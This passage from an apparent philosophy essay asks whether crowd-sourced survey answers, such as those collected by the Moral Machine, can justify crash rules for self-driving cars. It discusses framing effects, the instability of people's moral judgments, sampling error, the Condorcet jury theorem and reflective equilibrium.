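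They therefore asked 102 people about three crashes, between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Respondents could save either person or choose a third option, which was one of the three impartial rules, stated in full. When the rule was to stay on course, 76.1% chose it, compared with 67.0% for random choice and 61.1% for alternation. Who was at risk affected the answers more than which rule was offered. Respondents chose the impartial option 89.5% of the time when the two people differed in gender and 73.5% when they differed in status, but only 41.2% when they differed in age. In the other 58.8% of answers about age, they saved the child.

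| Third option offered | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

A large majority wants cars to ignore gender, however the researchers describe the alternative. Whether a majority wants cars to ignore age depends on that description. The lowest figure comes from a small sample and could easily be wrong by ten points. But Bigman is an author of all three studies in the table, and this result is the least favourable to his original claim, which is some reason to trust it.

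Some of the decline is reasonable. A person may like the idea of treating people equally until she learns that it means deciding by coin toss whether a child dies. If this explains the decline, the more specific question gives the better answer, and about half the public would let age count. But the specific options may also have had drawbacks of their own. Respondents who, like Marta, dislike leaving a death to chance might have accepted a different rule that ignored age if they had been offered one.

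A third possibility is that many people have no settled view about age for a survey to find. Awad and colleagues suggest that the two methods may tap "fragmented, inconsistent preferences", and none of these studies can rule this out. All the figures also concern children and elderly people, and someone who would save a child of eight over a woman of 80 may not want to rank a man of 35 above a man of 50. A government could honestly report that most people favour the young when they must choose, but not yet that most people want age in the rule.

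### Wording, pictures and the law

A *framing effect* is a change of answer caused by wording, order or presentation that should make no moral difference. If people answer differently when the word "kill" is left out, that is a framing effect, because the same people die either way. Replacing a coin toss with staying on course changes who dies, which gives people a reason to answer differently.

Psychologists have found many framing effects in trolley cases. In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, Furey and Hill (2020) cite studies in which the order of the cases or small details of the story changed people's judgments, and they complain that the Moral Machine leaves such details ambiguous. One of the two asked relatives to try the site. Some thought a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor and others thought it was a patient, so they reached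 different verdicts. The site's written descriptions were optional, so an analyst can't tell whether someone who chose to save that figure saw a doctor or a patient.

Replacing text with realistic scenes seems to matter less, at least for crash dilemmas. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) had 85 people choose between obstacles on a road. Half used a virtual-reality headset and half an ordinary screen, and everyone saw both a realistic road and a version with words in place of the figures. In a second experiment, 93 people made similar choices in virtual reality with more or less time to respond. Across the conditions, participants saved children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%.

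The clearest effect of realism was that participants in the second experiment valued elderly people more highly when they saw them than when they read the word "elderly". Sütfeld and colleagues offer two explanations. The word may reduce a person to their age, in which case the text would be distorting people's judgments, or the computer-generated pensioners may have looked younger, in which case the pictures would be. The participants were mostly students. They always had to choose between two lanes, so the agreement between formats can't answer the complaint about the missing third option.

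Answers to other kinds of moral question change more when pictures replace text. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) presented professional ethicists with stories about ordinary driving in which nobody's life was at risk. In one, a parent hurrying a child to school reaches a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision. About half of the 457 ethicists in the final sample read the stories, and the rest watched them as computer-generated video clips. Both groups rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10.

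| Difference in average rating | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good rather than bad character | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying rather than breaking the traffic rule | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision rather than a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rule more favourably than drivers who obeyed it, while ethicists who watched the stories as videos did the opposite. Cecchini and colleagues had not expected this and say they have no compelling explanation. An earlier study with the same kind of text had not found the reversal, so it may not replicate. The videos also opened with vivid scenes of cruelty, which could have drawn attention to the driver's character and away from the later collision. The stories concerned human drivers and small mishaps, so the results don't overturn the finding about crashes. But they show that a trained ethicist's judgment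 can depend on the format, and that formats which produce similar answers to one kind of question can produce different answers to another.

People may also answer differently when they know what the law requires. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, told 952 Americans about Charlie, an artificial pilot whose car swerves to avoid a falling tree and heads towards two cyclists. Charlie drives into a ditch instead, which spares the cyclists but seriously injures the passenger. Some participants read that the law requires a car to minimise casualties, others that it must protect its passengers first, and the rest that the law does not address the question.

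The crash and Charlie's decision were the same in both versions, but the law differed. When the law favoured minimising casualties, 45% judged sacrificing the passenger morally required and 9% judged it morally prohibited. When the law put passengers first, 31% judged it required and 16% judged it prohibited.

These people were not obviously mistaken. A law can give passengers and cyclists legitimate expectations, and many people think there is some moral duty to obey it. Most participants would probably have given the same answer under either law, since the shares moved by 14 points at most. But such answers become a problem when a legislator uses them to decide what the law should be. As Huang points out, a law can raise approval of the principle it contains, and that approval can then seem to justify the law. A survey taken after a country has adopted a rule may partly measure the rule's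 influence.

### Passengers, buyers and real victims

Owen judged the crash as a spectator. On the road he would be a passenger, a pedestrian or the owner of the car, and people's answers change with the role. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), three members of the Moral Machine team, described the best-known conflict in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Furey and Hill quote their report that people tend to agree that everyone would be better off if cars minimised casualties, yet have a personal reason to ride in a car that protects its passengers at all costs. If both kinds were on sale, people would like others to ride in the car that saves the most lives, but few would be willing to ride in it themselves.

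Suppose that a town has ten unavoidable crashes a year, and that in each one the car must kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. Ten people die if every car saves the most lives, and 20 die if every car protects its passenger. The townspeople all walk as well as ride, so each of them is more likely to die when every car protects its passenger. But a single buyer who switches to a protective car removes the risk that her own car will sacrifice her, and adds very little to the town's total deaths. Everyone has the same reason to switch, and if they all do, 20 people die.

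Bonnefon and colleagues found that most people seemed to disapprove of a law requiring every driverless car to save the most lives. They also warn that such a law might delay the adoption of these cars so much that more people would die because of the delay than the law would save.

The two answers don't contradict each other, because one is about what all cars should do and the other is about which car to buy. A person who says which car she would buy has something to gain, so Rawls would not count her answer as a considered judgment about whose interest should prevail, but a manufacturer who wants to forecast sales needs that answer. Carmakers can also get into trouble by giving buyers what they want. Huang recounts that after news stories in 2016 reported that self-driving Mercedes-Benz cars would put their passengers ahead of pedestrians, the parent company, Daimler, issued a statement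 denying it.

Even the answers about buying were hypothetical, since no such car was for sale. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether people's answers to imagined dilemmas match what they do when they believe the harm is real. Participants first answered classic trolley cases. They then had to choose between letting five mice receive an electric shock and giving the shock to a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. A separate, smaller group only imagined the choice.

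People's answers to the trolley problems didn't predict what they did to the mice, but they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision. People who only imagined the mice were also twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who faced them.

Bialek (2019) and co-authors reject the conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas tell us little about real moral decisions. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, note that they had already compared imagined and real dilemmas in several earlier studies, and that Bostyn and colleagues had changed the victims to mice and the harm to a shock. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, reply that their sample was large enough to detect a link between trolley answers and decisions in the real mouse dilemma if there was one. Trolley answers had a correlation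 of about 0.21 with answers to the imagined mouse dilemma, and the sample gave a 97% chance of detecting a link of that strength in the real one.

This defence makes a strong link between survey answers and behaviour unlikely, though a single yes-or-no decision about mice is a crude measure of how someone behaves. The experiment counts more against survey answers as forecasts of behaviour than as moral judgments. People sometimes do what they believe is wrong, and a participant who shocked the one mouse may have found the courage to go against her principles, or may have been flustered. Like someone answering a survey, whoever writes a car's rule imagines the victims and will never face them when the decision is made. But the main argument for consulting the Moral Machine was that it helps to predict how the public will react to real cars and deaths, and a gap between imagined and real choices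 matters a great deal for that purpose.

### A choice in one crash and a rule for every car

Some philosophers think that no improvement in wording or realism would help, because a single crash is the wrong thing to ask about. Jaques writes in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." A rule applies in every car that runs it, and people adapt to it. Lin's motorcyclists, for example, might stop wearing helmets. Jaques therefore argues that we should ask what kind of world a rule would create, which a picture of one crash hides.

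Jaques's main example is a supermarket car park where every car spares children at the expense of the old. Children could run about safely, but the danger would keep old people from using the shop. If cars protected people in the street by swerving onto the pavement, everyone would learn to walk in the street. A rule that sacrifices jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for a minor offence. Each choice might look acceptable in a single crash. Jaques draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that a series of individually just transactions can have disastrous cumulative effects.

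People who think about the whole system can also consider options that the dilemma excludes. A city can build guardrails and better crossings so that the choice arises less often, and Jaques thinks a random rule may be fairest for the remaining cases.

The car park example is exaggerated. A rule about unavoidable crashes applies only when the car can't stop, and cars in car parks move slowly. Suppose that once a year, a car in a large car park must hit either a child or an old person. A coin toss would kill one old person every two years on average, and a rule that always spares the child would kill one every year. Old people could fairly resent the difference, but they could still shop there. The example becomes more serious if the rule is a set of weights that the car uses all the time, of the kind Lin describes. A car that gives less weight to hitting an old person might pass a little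 closer to every old person on every street.

A better reply to Jaques is that surveys can ask about policies, as Bigman and Gray did when they asked how cars should be programmed. Their results support her conclusion, since most people rejected rules based on personal features. But they cast doubt on her view that people are tempted to sacrifice the old because the question focuses on an individual crash. The two-option group in the first study also answered a question about policy, and 96.1% of them chose to spare the young. Answers changed when people could choose equality, and the word "programmed" was not enough by itself. However, a one-line question doesn't explain what a policy would do to a car park or a pavement. Researchers could test Jaques's claim by describing those effects to half of the respondents. If she is right, support for sparing the young would fall in that half.

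Furey and Hill argue that the Moral Machine itself puts people off buying self-driving cars. They believe that it presents only cases in which saving the greater number seems right, and so leads people to think that a moral car would sacrifice their family. In other cases, people don't insist on saving the greater number. Most think it wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others, and most would allow a parent to let a trolley kill five strangers rather than divert it onto the parent's own four children. Furey and Hill conclude that morality doesn't require a car to maximise the number of survivors, so the car that people think moral need not differ from the one they would buy. The supposed conflict frightens people away from a technology that would prevent far more deaths than any crash rule could cause, because human error causes most accidents.

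They are right that a few strange cases can distract from the ordinary benefits of safer driving. But their account of the website leaves out that visitors also gave considerable weight to who was obeying the signal. Bonnefon and colleagues published their findings in the month the website opened, so its visitors can't have been the source of the conflict they reported. In reply to a similar objection, Furey and Hill say that public attention rose sharply when the project began, and that the confusion is worth correcting whatever its origin.

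The example of the parent also proves less than Furey and Hill need. We may excuse a father who can't bring himself to kill his own children, but it doesn't follow that a company may sell a million cars that put their passengers first. Jaques's distinction between a person and a policy applies here: in the town with ten crashes a year, extending the father's excuse to every car led to ten more deaths. Furey and Hill also claim that the website deters buyers, but they don't compare people who have used it with people who haven't. An experimenter could randomly assign people to play the game or read about braking distances, then ask both groups whether they would ride in the car.

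## Do people answer the same way twice, and can a large sample correct for it if not?

In the framing experiments, researchers changed something about the question and looked at how the answers changed. They can also ask the same question again on another day. If Owen spares the girl on Monday and the grandmother on Thursday, with the same pictures and no new facts, a carmaker can't tell which answer to follow. The Moral Machine can't show how often this happens, because its visitors almost never saw the same dilemma twice. Better evidence comes from studies in which people repeatedly decide who should receive a donor kidney.

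### The same two patients, ten times

*Response stability* is the share of repetitions of one question in which a person gives his or her own most frequent answer:

stability = times the person gave their most frequent answer ÷ times they answered the question

Suppose a researcher shows Owen the same two kidney patients in ten sessions, and he chooses patient A eight times and patient B twice. His stability, the share of sessions in which he gave his more common answer, is 80%. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because with two options the lowest possible score is 50%. Someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 62% over ten sessions, since heads and tails usually don't split five to five. If the researcher had asked Owen in only two of the ten sessions, picked at random, there would have been a 36% chance that his answers differed.

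*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two experiments of this kind, with 30 and 82 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, and in each session they made 60 choices between two fictional patients. In the larger experiment, the patients differed in how many years of life they would gain, how many elderly dependents they had, how long they had waited, how many hours they could work afterwards, and how obese they were.

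The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and twice per session in the larger experiment. The patients swapped sides at random and their features were listed in a new order, which made the repetition harder to notice. Swapping sides also helps identify anyone who always picks the patient on the left, because that person's stability would fall towards 50%.

The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be easy. In one, both patients would gain ten years, but one had waited seven years and had a normal weight, while the other had waited one year and was morbidly obese. They meant the other three pairs to divide people. In one of these, patient A would gain ten years, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work longer hours, but had waited only three years and had no dependents.

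| Pair (larger experiment) | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Disputed 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Disputed 2 (ten years against 20) | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Disputed 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People hardly ever changed their answers to the easy pairs, but on the disputed ones they departed from their usual answer about one time in seven or eight. Consistency varied widely between people, with some participants scoring 100% on the disputed pairs and others 50%. Only five of the 52 people in the analysis never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

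Accidental clicks probably don't explain much of this inconsistency. After each choice in the larger experiment, participants saw which patient was about to get the kidney and had to confirm or go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the disputed pairs. Some may have clicked "Yes, continue" without reading, but a participant who noticed a mistake could easily fix it.

The samples were small to begin with, and the analysis covers only the 19 people in one and the 52 in the other who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. People who return repeatedly to answer questions about kidneys are probably more conscientious than those who answer a casual survey, so the figures would overstate how consistently people answer casual surveys. But making 600 similar choices could also bore people into carelessness, which would have the opposite effect. It isn't clear which effect is larger,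 and nobody has shown that dilemmas about cars would give the same percentages.

The researchers also used the pairs that didn't repeat. They trained a separate statistical model on each participant's answers from each session, then checked how often two models would choose the same patient. In the larger experiment, models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time and models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

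That comparison slightly understates how consistent people are. Each model used to compare strangers learned from all of a person's sessions, while each model used to compare a person with herself learned from only one, and a model with less data makes more mistakes. To test for such mistakes, the researchers invented a decision-maker who always followed a fixed list of priorities. Models of that imaginary person's separate sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from the modelling, and about nine percentage points came from the people themselves.

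### Changes of side and changes of mind

People also give unstable answers to moral questions that don't involve kidneys. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six trolley-style dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and repeated them six to eight days later with new names for the characters. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

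About half of the ratings changed at least slightly. On average, 14% of participants moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The average change of side covered more than three and a half points, so few were small adjustments around the middle. More than half of the participants changed sides on at least one of the six dilemmas.

A changed answer isn't a problem if the person has a good reason for it, such as learning a new fact. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that a change made for a reason should usually last, so they brought people back for a third round. The changes usually didn't last, and people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these people accounted for fewer than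 a fifth of the changes.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong see a philosophical problem in changing answers, because two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. If the person can't tell which one is, neither deserves much trust. They compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent people. Rawls set a related requirement, counting only judgments that stay the same across similar cases at other times.

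They also admit that the survey may be at fault, since people might hold steady moral views in real life that a rating scale fails to capture. That wouldn't help an engineer who takes her rule from the survey, because she sees only the ratings.

A person who thinks that two patients have equally strong claims may choose A today and B tomorrow without making a mistake either time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* raises this possibility and adds that the patients themselves won't be indifferent to the choice. If people switch because they find the claims equal, I think their answers are no evidence for a rule that always gives the kidney to A, and they might be some evidence for a lottery.

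### Which answer should a machine learn?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger kidney study, examined how people's ways of choosing change. It began with 1,410 participants and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The study described each patient by eight features, including past violent crimes and number of child dependents, and repeated six pairs of patients that ranged from easy to difficult. In the easiest pair, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest the features split four against four. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

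Keswani and colleagues then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature in each session. Nearly half of the participants gave fairly stable answers and relied increasingly on the features that mattered most to them. Another 55 weighed many features in much the same way throughout, although their answers to the repeated pairs varied. A further 153 changed both their answers and their weights, so a feature could count heavily one day and little another.

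The reason the weights changed matters. Someone who ends up looking only at years of life gained may have worked out that this is what she cares about, or she may be tired of reading eight lines about each patient. A hospital would want its software to follow her later choices in the first case and her earlier ones in the second, but her choices can look identical in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons, which raises the problem with Owen's tap again.

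The instability also makes people harder to model. The team trained programs on part of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. When a program was trained on one person's answers alone, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and weights both varied than for people who were stable in both. When a language model was trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was only five points, but this model predicted every group less accurately. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable people also got worse as more time passed after training.

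Asking more questions of the same type may not correct for inconsistent answers. A program learns little about a person's weights from easy pairs, because almost any sensible weights lead to the same choice. It learns most from close calls, where a small difference in weights changes the choice, but people answer those least consistently.

### Slow answers and hard cases

Slower answers tended to be less stable, the opposite of what we would expect if haste caused the instability. On the pair in which patient A would gain 10 years and patient B 20, participants took 9.1 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they departed from it. Keswani and colleagues also found a modest link between longer response times and lower stability.

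People may hesitate and change their answers because a choice is close, so the link between the two doesn't show that thinking makes people unstable. Similarly, students spend longer on the exam questions they get wrong because hard questions take longer and produce more mistakes. The kidney data fit this explanation. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* estimates, from each participant's other choices, how far apart the two patients were in that person's own priorities. The closer the patients were, the less stable the answers were, with a correlation of 0.43 on the disputed pairs.

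One problem with this explanation is that the link with response time remained after Keswani and colleagues allowed for how hard each pair was for each person. But they inferred the difficulty from a simple model that adds up weighted features, and a pair can be hard for reasons that such a model misses. For example, a participant whose brother drank may find one particular patient very hard to judge. Their least stable group also answered faster than the group whose answers wavered while their weights stayed the same, and one would expect the opposite if thinking caused the instability.

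Participants chose their own pace, and their response times differed by a few seconds. Only an experiment that makes some people think longer than others can separate the effect of longer thinking from the effect of a harder case.

### When errors cancel

Supporters of large surveys can accept all this and may still say that each person doesn't need to be consistent. They want to know what the public prefers, and they expect random errors in one direction to offset random errors in the other. The team that built the voting program from the Moral Machine data expected much of the noise in the data to cancel this way.

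A large sample can correct for random errors up to a point. Suppose 60% of people favour A, 40% favour B, and 15% of all answers are reversed at random. A keeps 85% of its supporters, which is 51% of everyone, and gains 15% of B's supporters, which is another 6%, so A still gets 57%.

With 100 respondents, chance would put B ahead about one time in 15, but with 10,000 this would almost never happen. Random flips at any rate below one half shrink A's lead, but a large enough sample will still show that A is ahead.

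However, a large sample doesn't correct the 57% to 60%. Ten million respondents would still give 57%, only more precisely. The error matters if a decision depends on the size of the majority. A country that required two-thirds support before letting age into the rule would wrongly reject a proposal with 70% support, because the survey would show 64%. Researchers can correct the figure if they know how often people flip their answers, but to learn that they must ask the same people the same question more than once.

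*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* warns that patient A's 52.9% in the closest pair is hard to trust when the average stability is 86.4%. I would blame the small sample instead. Only 52 people answered, so chance alone could easily move the result by five points. If supporters of both patients changed their answers equally often, the changes would have made A's lead look smaller than it was, and the corrected figure would be about 54%.

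The more serious weakness is the assumption that people on both sides give the opposite answer equally often. Suppose the 60% who favour A hold their view weakly and give the opposite answer 25% of the time, while the 40% who favour B are surer and do so only 5% of the time. A then gets 47% of the answers, 45% from its own supporters and 2% from B's. B wins the survey, although most people, asked repeatedly, would usually choose A. A larger sample would only make this wrong result look more certain, even though each person's errors are random.

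The kidney studies give some reason to expect this, because they found that people waver more when the choice is close for them. If one side of a public dispute feels torn and the other doesn't, their errors won't cancel. One could reasonably argue that people with weaker convictions should count for less, but a survey that gives them less weight by accident is doing more than correcting for noise.

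### Errors that most people share

Errors don't cancel out when most people make the same mistake. Suppose 80% of a country's people believe, as the voters in the hill town did, that hard braking is always safest. A survey of 100 people will find about 80% in favour of hard braking, with a standard error of four percentage points. A survey of a million people will measure the same false belief more precisely, with a standard error of 0.04 points, but cars that follow the majority's answer will still skid.

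Asking people repeatedly wouldn't reveal the problem either. Someone who believes that braking is safest will say so all ten times and score 100% for stability. High stability therefore rules out random error, but not errors that people repeat consistently.

The form of a question can produce a shared error too. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents preferred equal treatment, but the forced choices that left out this option hid that preference, and adding respondents could not have revealed it. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report a similar problem across six studies with 719 participants in total. People's view of which of two actions in a sacrificial dilemma is morally better can reverse when the researcher asks in a different way, even if the two ways ought to be equivalent. Even with a million respondents for each method, a researcher could get two very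 precise rankings that contradict each other.

The error can also come from a whole culture. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, imagine a society that glorifies youth, dreads ageing, or values people too much for what they may still produce. Most of its members might then wrongly believe that cars should endanger the old to protect the young. Schuster and Kilov claim only that a reasonable person could think this belief is wrong, not that it is. Such a person has no reason to be swayed by the Moral Machine's large sample, since a widespread prejudice would produce the same data.

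### What a jury of a hundred and one can prove

A large survey can show what people favour, and a well-known argument holds that it can also show what is *right*. The argument rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

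The effect is surprisingly strong, and it works in both directions:

| Chance that each voter is right | Chance that a majority of 101 voters is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 98% |
| 45% | about 16% |

Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time. With 1,001 voters who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right less than once in a thousand votes.

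The voters' independence also matters. If all 101 voters take their opinion from the same newspaper, which is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time, because there is in effect one voter.

Schuster and Kilov argue that the Moral Machine doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its dilemmas mix many variables and raise questions on which people deeply disagree, so ordinary people can't be expected to judge them as reliably as they judge easy cases. There is therefore no reason to expect a system trained on their answers to do better than a typical person.

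The difficulty of the cases alone doesn't quite establish this. Random guessing between two options is right half the time, and the theorem requires only slightly better accuracy. If people were right 51% of the time, a majority of 10,001 would be right about 98% of the time. Hard cases prevent us from relying on the theorem only if they pull people towards the wrong answer or we can't tell whether they do.

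Schuster and Kilov have a better argument for the second possibility. Programs that recognise faces learn from ordinary people's labels, yet they can identify blurred faces that no person could. We trust them because someone can test them on photographs of known people. A program might do well on Barack Obama, even blurred, and badly on Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, if the people who labelled its photographs had never heard of him. Testing would reveal the difference. No one has an answer key for disputed moral questions, so nobody can check whether the crowd's judgment about the young and the old is as reliable as its knowledge of Obama or as poor as its knowledge of Rudd.

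The vote can't show whether the voters meet the theorem's condition on reliability, because checking that requires already knowing the right answer, which the vote was supposed to supply. In the Moral Machine dilemmas that set young against old, the younger group survived about three quarters of the time. If sparing the young is right, the visitors' answers were right about 75% of the time, and the condition holds. If it is wrong, they were right about 25% of the time, and the theorem predicts that a huge crowd will almost certainly choose the wrong side.

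People can be reliable on easy questions and share a bias on hard ones, as the labellers did with faces. If people reliably judge that a car should spare a child rather than a cat, that is a fair reason not to dismiss popular judgment altogether, and perhaps to give it some trust when the choice is between a child and a pensioner. But it doesn't show whether they share a bias in that harder case.

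### Who answered

All of this assumes that the respondents resemble the people the rule will affect. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and young men were over-represented among them. Self-selection is therefore another error that adding more visitors of the same kind couldn't correct.

Awad and colleagues found that none of the six traits in their survey, such as age and gender, reversed any preference, which is a serious reply. They also cite an analysis that reweights the respondents to correct for the make-up of the sample, as a further sign that the data are reliable.

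Among the people who answered, the skew seems to make little difference. The preference for sparing women was 0.06 weaker among men than among women. If 70% of the respondents were men, giving men and women equal weight would raise the average preference for women from 0.12 to about 0.13, too little to change anyone's conclusion. Religion had some of the larger effects, but none of the six characteristics changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1.

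The reply is weaker about people who never visited the website. A 75-year-old who finds a website about driverless cars, plays its game and fills in a survey may have more in common with a 25-year-old visitor than with her own neighbours. Reweighting makes her answers count for more, but it can't show how her neighbours would have answered. The survey also covered only six characteristics. People who can't drive, or who use a wheelchair and cross the road slowly, have an obvious interest in the rule, but the comparisons don't show whether they agree with everyone else.

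Agreement on the direction of a preference also does not settle how much weight the rule should give it. Two groups may both favour the young, one slightly and the other overwhelmingly, and a car may act differently depending on which group it follows. Countries can differ in the same way, and one supplied 448,125 respondents while another supplied only 101, so the worldwide averages mainly reflect the places where the website was popular.

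## Why would reflection give a moral judgment more authority?

A bigger sample can't show whether a widely shared answer is right. Philosophers usually check a moral judgment by comparing it with other judgments and with general principles, then changing whatever doesn't fit. The goal is a state they call *reflective equilibrium*. Many of them think a judgment that survives this process is more credible than an untested one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this process the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and most philosophers use it without naming it. They propose a principle, try it on examples, and if it clashes with one, either amend the principle or give up their judgment about the example.

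### Owen tests his answer

Suppose Owen, who saved the girl at the bus stop, mentions the game to his sister that evening. She thinks age should never decide who lives. Owen agrees, but he still wants the car to spare the girl. He can't keep both views, because a car that never considers age has no reason to favour the girl over the grandmother.

He could give up his judgment about the girl, or he could reject or narrow his sister's principle. To choose between them he needs more of his own judgments to compare. He thinks about other crashes and finds that he has no preference between a man of 35 and a man of 50, or between a man and a woman of the same age. He then tries three principles on all three cases:

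| Owen's judgment | Age never decides | Spare whoever has more years left | Spare people under 70 over people above 70, and otherwise ignore age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the girl of 8, not the woman of 80 | conflicts | fits | fits |
| No preference between men of 35 and 50 | fits | conflicts | fits |
| No preference between a man and a woman of the same age | fits | conflicts | fits |

The second principle fails the last test because women live longer than men on average. Rich people also live longer than poor people, so the principle would favour them too, which Owen hadn't expected. The third principle is a version of the fair innings argument, the idea that everyone should get a reasonable span of life before anyone gets more. It fits everything Owen believes, so he adopts it, keeping his answer and revising his sister's principle.

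Owen is now in a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, in which a principle matches the judgments he started with, after only minor changes. Rawls and Norman Daniels, another American philosopher who developed the method, describe this version without endorsing it. Owen wanted to save the girl and looked for a principle that would let him, so he has mostly made his first opinion look more respectable.

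To reach a *wide* reflective equilibrium, Owen must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and whatever he can learn from other fields. He must be prepared to give up any of his judgments. Rawls treated even firm convictions as only "provisional fixed points".

Owen's sister begins with the cut-off. If a car must hit someone of 69 or someone of 71, the older one dies every time because of a two-year difference. Owen could replace the cut-off with a gradual scale, but that would give the man of 35 a small advantage over the man of 50, which Owen had rejected. The cut-off also gives a car no reason to prefer a boy of 15 to a man of 60, and if that seems wrong to Owen, he will have to revise his view further.

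Owen then tries the *original position* from Rawls's theory of justice, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. He imagines that he doesn't know his age. Suppose a person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the child in such a crash and the same chance of later being the pensioner. If cars toss a coin, Owen has a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying this way as a child and the same chance as a pensioner. If cars always spare the child, he has no chance of dying this way as a child and a 1 in 100,000 chance as a pensioner. The total risk is practically the same, but he loses far more years if he dies at 8 than at 80. Someone who didn't know his age would therefore have a good reason to choose the rule that spares the child.

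This argument applies to age because everyone who lives long enough is young first and old later, but it doesn't carry over to gender or race. His sister can reply that no driverless car protected today's pensioners when they were children, so they would bear the extra risk without having had the benefit. Owen will accept her principle and drop his first answer if he decides that this unfairness matters more, but he will keep his answer if he sees the unfairness as a temporary drawback.

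According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the process ends when the person no longer feels inclined to revise any of the judgments, principles or theories. Nobody strictly reaches that point, because there are always more arguments to consider. Rawls compared his own theory with only a few familiar rivals and said that this brought it closer to the ideal without reaching it.

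The description also leaves it unclear how much a person should change at each step. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun answer the complaint that the method is too vague to be spelled out consistently. They built a formal model of it that contains a person's commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. Such a model can show that the procedure makes sense, but that wouldn't show that its results are true.

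### The argument against quick answers

The case against using quick responses can now be set out in steps:

1. A person's first answer to a moral case may come from prejudice, habit or accident, so the fact that someone gives it doesn't justify it.
2. A moral judgment becomes justified if it survives wide reflective equilibrium.
3. Nothing else justifies a moral judgment.
4. Quick responses have not been through reflective equilibrium.
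5. Quick responses are therefore unjustified, and have no epistemic authority over a machine's rule.

The conclusion about Owen's tap doesn't depend on Premise 2, but without that premise, Marta's judgment might be no better than his. The argument also doesn't address democratic authority.

Premise 4 is false of respondents who thought the question through years ago. But their answers look the same in the data as everyone else's, so a carmaker has no evidence that anyone has tested a particular answer. For the carmaker's purposes, this is nearly the same as the answer being untested.

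### The case for first answers

People who defend intuitions reject premise 3, the claim that only reflective equilibrium can justify a moral judgment. Savulescu and colleagues hold that intuitions about cases, including those the Moral Machine collected, can give a moral judgment some justification if they meet certain conditions. Such an intuition no longer does so if someone shows that it came from prejudice or bias.

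Their main reason is that moral theories depend on intuitions too. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgment of some kind. Reflection must therefore start from judgments it hasn't yet supported. If those had no credibility, it is hard to see how comparing them with one another could produce any. Anyone who trusts the method has to give first answers at least a little weight, which makes premise 3 too strong.

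Savulescu and colleagues also argue that a theorist who ignores the public's intuitions will rely instead on those of a few philosophers, whose lives and temperaments may be unusual. They call this exchanging the tyranny of the majority for "the tyranny of the unusual few". They think the public's intuitions should be given no weight only if someone shows that those intuitions are uniquely untrustworthy.

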